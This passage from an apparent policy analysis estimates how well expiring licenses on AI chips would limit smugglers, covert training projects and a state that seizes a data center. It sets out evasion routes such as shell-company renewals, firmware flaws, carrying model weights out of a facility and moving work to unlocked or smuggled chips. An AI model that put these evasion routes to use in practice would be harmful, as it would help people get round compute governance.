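The best current estimate seems to be that the stock triples each year, which means it doubles every seven and a half months. At that rate, 20 months of idleness would leave the holder with about a sixth of its former share instead of a quarter. The rate may not last, though. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising so quickly after 2026.

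Idle chips may lose their share of world capacity even faster when the work is running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. This work depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, a holder whose chips sat idle for 20 months would be left with 8% of its former share.

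However, the holder's share would have fallen just as far if the chips had been working. The outage hurts because the holder can't use the chips in the months when they would make up the largest share of world computing power. We can measure that loss by weighting each day's work by the chips' share on that day. If world computing power triples each year and new chips last three years, the holder would lose 87% of the chips' lifetime value in a 20-month outage that starts immediately.

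The same calculation shows how much value the holder gets during the window, before there is any outage.

| License | Share of lifetime value used before expiry |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 9% |
| 180 days | 43% |

A six-month license therefore gives away nearly half of what the lock is meant to protect, even if nobody removes it. A short outage also has little effect. In the fast case from the discussion of lock removal, the holder loses about three days and its share falls by only 1%. In the slow case, the holder loses about ten months and is left with 40%.

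Share is probably the right measure if the danger is a contest between the holder and better-equipped defenders. If the danger is that someone completes a particular task, such as designing a weapon, the number of chips other people own may not matter much. Better software also lets the same chips do more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains some of that fall, but a fleet that restarted after 20 months could download newer models and might do far more useful work than on the day it stopped.

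### Running a model takes much less than training one

The best argument against relying on delay is that a holder may not need much time. Someone who already has a trained model can start using it in the first minute of the window.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations. Training it took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough to write about 47 trillion tokens.

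An imaginary project might need 10,000 AI agents to work together for four days, for example to find a difficult proof or search a large program for weaknesses. It would fit within a one-week license with three days to spare.

A rough calculation suggests how many chips such an effort needs. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and a chip that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second manages 10% of that, because it often waits for data from memory:

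tokens per second per chip = 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 500

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one chip can run ten agents, so 10,000 agents need 1,000 chips. A bigger model, or agents that keep rereading long documents, might raise that to several thousand chips, but many holders could still supply that many.

| License | How many four-day projects fit, one after another |
|---|---|
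| 1 day | None |
| 7 days | 1 |
| 30 days | 7 |
| 180 days | 45 |

A holder with more chips could run several projects at once, but couldn't necessarily finish one sooner, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A one-day license might therefore stop a project with such steps, however many chips the holder had.

Results obtained before the licenses expire, such as a proof, a stolen file or a working cyberattack, also stay useful after the chips stop. But a holder who wants to monitor a population, run a business or keep up a long campaign of attacks needs chips every day, so an outage does much more damage to those plans.

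Access to a capable model doesn't necessarily lead to widespread harm within weeks. Epoch AI's polls with Ipsos in June and September 2026, described on its *Data Insights* page, found no detectable rise in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But a poll of the public could easily miss a few serious attacks on well-chosen targets.

### Chips that never had a lock

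A holder facing an outage can also move its work elsewhere. A trained model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so somebody could carry it out of the building even in a one-day window.

No AI chip in use today is known to need an expiring license, so there are plenty of places to take the model.

| Stock of unlocked chips | H100 equivalents |
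|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
| H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024 | About 3.6 million |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 | 132,000 |

The smuggling figure is the median estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives Chinese companies' total as 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but this probably leaves out most of the smuggled chips, since adding Epoch AI's median gives about 1.8 million, which is consistent with the one-third share.

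China's own chips are a smaller source. The Huawei figure comes from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which gives 2.96 million for Nvidia in the same quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

Someone who needs only 1,000 chips doesn't need a government's help to find them. One black-market vendor quoted by Epoch AI said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, so four or five such orders would be enough. Epoch AI also notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centers outside China, with some restrictions.

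Unlocked chips can replace a small fleet fairly easily, but they probably can't replace hundreds of thousands of locked chips within a few months. Smugglers took about two years to bring an estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents into China, and those chips already have owners who want to use them. Epoch AI also reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight.

The supply of unlocked chips will keep growing until manufacturers start selling locked ones, which wouldn't happen before mid-2028 on CNAS's development estimates. If the stock triples in 2026 and then grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 240 million H100 equivalents by then. Those chips will eventually wear out, but for several years a holder will be able to run a model on them instead of on locked chips.

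### A smuggler with 5,000 chips

Several known smuggling cases are about this size. Epoch AI lists alleged diversions of roughly 4,800, 5,600 and 10,000 chips. In the first case, the broker's resale price was $230 million, or about $48,000 per chip. At that price, 5,000 chips would cost a buyer about $240 million.

Suppose each chip has a dated license, renewed on the day the chip leaves Malaysia, and shipping takes two weeks. Suppose also that the issuer won't renew again without a location check, and that the smuggler hasn't extracted the chips' keys. The buyer then has only the days left on the licenses when the chips arrive.

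A rental price shows what those days are worth. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That is at most $50,000 a year for each H100 equivalent.

| License | Days of use in China | Rental value of 5,000 chips, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | Nothing |
| 30 days | 16 | $11 million |
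| 180 days | 166 | $114 million |

With a one-day or 30-day license, the chips are not worth buying unless the buyer can remove the lock. Even with a six-month license, the buyer pays more than twice what the remaining time is worth, although a buyer who can't rent chips legally might accept that price. In that time, the buyer could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, more than GPT-4's training took, or run about 50,000 agents for five and a half months. A six-month license therefore undermines the smuggler's business but doesn't prevent serious use of the chips.

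With security blocks, the chips lose their allowance when the smuggler unplugs them, so none of the three license lengths would help the buyer. Licenses counted in clock cycles are worse for the issuer, because the smuggler can ship unused licenses with the chips without losing any of the allowance in transit.

The location check matters more here than the length of the license. Without it, the shell company could keep applying for renewals as if the chips were still in Malaysia and email each new license to China. Shortening the license to one day would then add paperwork without reducing how much computing the chips could do before an investigator discovered the fraud.

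A firmware flaw would also reverse the result. At the fast rate of 2,000 chips a day, the buyer could unlock all 5,000 in under three days and use them for years.

If the lock holds, smugglers will probably look for unlocked chips instead. The 5,000 they need are only 0.14% of the H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. In the early years, the license would make the locked chips worthless to this buyer but might only slightly reduce the buyer's total computing power.

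### A covert training project

The main opponent Petrie considers, a clandestine project with $1 billion, could buy 10,000 chips at the black-market price and have about half its money left for buildings, electricity and staff. Suppose instead that it buys them legally, through a respectable-looking cloud company, and secretly trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, the training takes 145 days.

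This holder stays online at first because it wants its licenses renewed. License length matters only after somebody finds out about the project. As long as the issuer suspects nothing, a one-day license restrains the project no more than a six-month one does, because the holder applies for a license 145 times.

Suppose an employee reports the project on day 60 and the issuer refuses all further renewals. The table assumes the worst timing for the issuer, where a 30-day license was renewed just before the report and a six-month license was issued on the first day.

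| License | Chips stop on | Training finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 61 | 42% |
| 30 days | Day 90 | 62% |
| 180 days | Day 180 | All of it, on day 145 |

The six-month license doesn't change the result, since the project finishes more than a month before it expires. The one-day and 30-day licenses interrupt the project, but the work already done isn't lost. Developers regularly save a copy of a partly trained model, called a *checkpoint*, and could continue from the latest one on other chips. If they could find 2,000 unlocked chips, finishing would take another 420 days under the one-day license and 275 under the 30-day license.

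During that time, the model the project is trying to build would become less valuable. According to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. After a delay of nine months or more, the project might well be able to download a better model than its own unfinished one. In this case the delay can amount to cancelling the project, and a license of either one day or 30 days is short enough to cause it.

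The same four-month gap makes it unclear how much the license prevents. A group that only wants a capable model can download one and skip the secret training. With 10,000 chips it couldn't catch up with the leading developers, because the run in this example is only a tenth the size of Grok 4's. Secret training would make sense only if the group wanted something that no developer releases, such as a model specialized for a dangerous purpose. But it might get that by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch and could easily fit within a 30-day license.

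Better algorithms will make this scenario harder to prevent. If the same model took half as many operations, the project would need 73 days, and a 30-day license renewed on day 60 would let it finish.

### An openly defiant owner with a model already loaded

Now suppose a government seizes a licensed data center with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, about the size of the Amazon site at New Carlisle, and announces that it will ignore the license issuer. A strong model is already running on the chips. Nobody has to detect the violation, since it is public, and the government doesn't care about losing future shipments.

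At ten agents per chip, the site could run seven million agents. In one day they would do 168 million agent-hours of work, 175 times what the imaginary four-day project needs. More agents don't always help, but this many could search thousands of programs for weaknesses at once. A working Firefox attack costs around $1,000, so the owner of a site that Epoch AI values at $35 billion could easily afford the search.

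With a one-day license, the holder would therefore have time after the seizure to do serious damage and copy the model onto unlocked chips, but it would lose most of its capacity the next day. With 50,000 unlocked chips elsewhere, it could then run half a million agents instead of seven million. It also couldn't finish a project that needed several days on the full cluster, or train a major new model there.

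A 30-day license changes much less. The holder could match Grok 4's training computation in three weeks, or finish several four-day projects one after another, each with far more than 10,000 agents. It would lose the cluster at the end of the month, but that would stop only plans that need more time, such as running millions of agents all year.

Other governments might be able to end this period early by cutting the power, if the holder doesn't control the supply. On chips with security blocks, a power cut would erase every allowance unless backup power kept the chips running. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle site's electrical capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts. Under the firmware design, the holder could load any licenses it had saved once the power returned.

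Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that held the record when it was seized would be only about 37% as large as the new record holder after a ten-month outage. By then, if open-weight models still trailed by about four months, anyone could download a model as good as the one the holder had seized. The holder would have lost its lead, and defenders would have had ten months to prepare, though they would also have to worry about everyone else with a copy.

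With a six-month license, the holder would have time for about 4.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> training operations, nearly nine times Grok 4's total. It could train a successor to the seized model and use that successor for months before the first chip stopped. Its engineers could spend the same six months looking for a flaw in the lock, with a strong model to help them, and finding one in time would prevent the outage.
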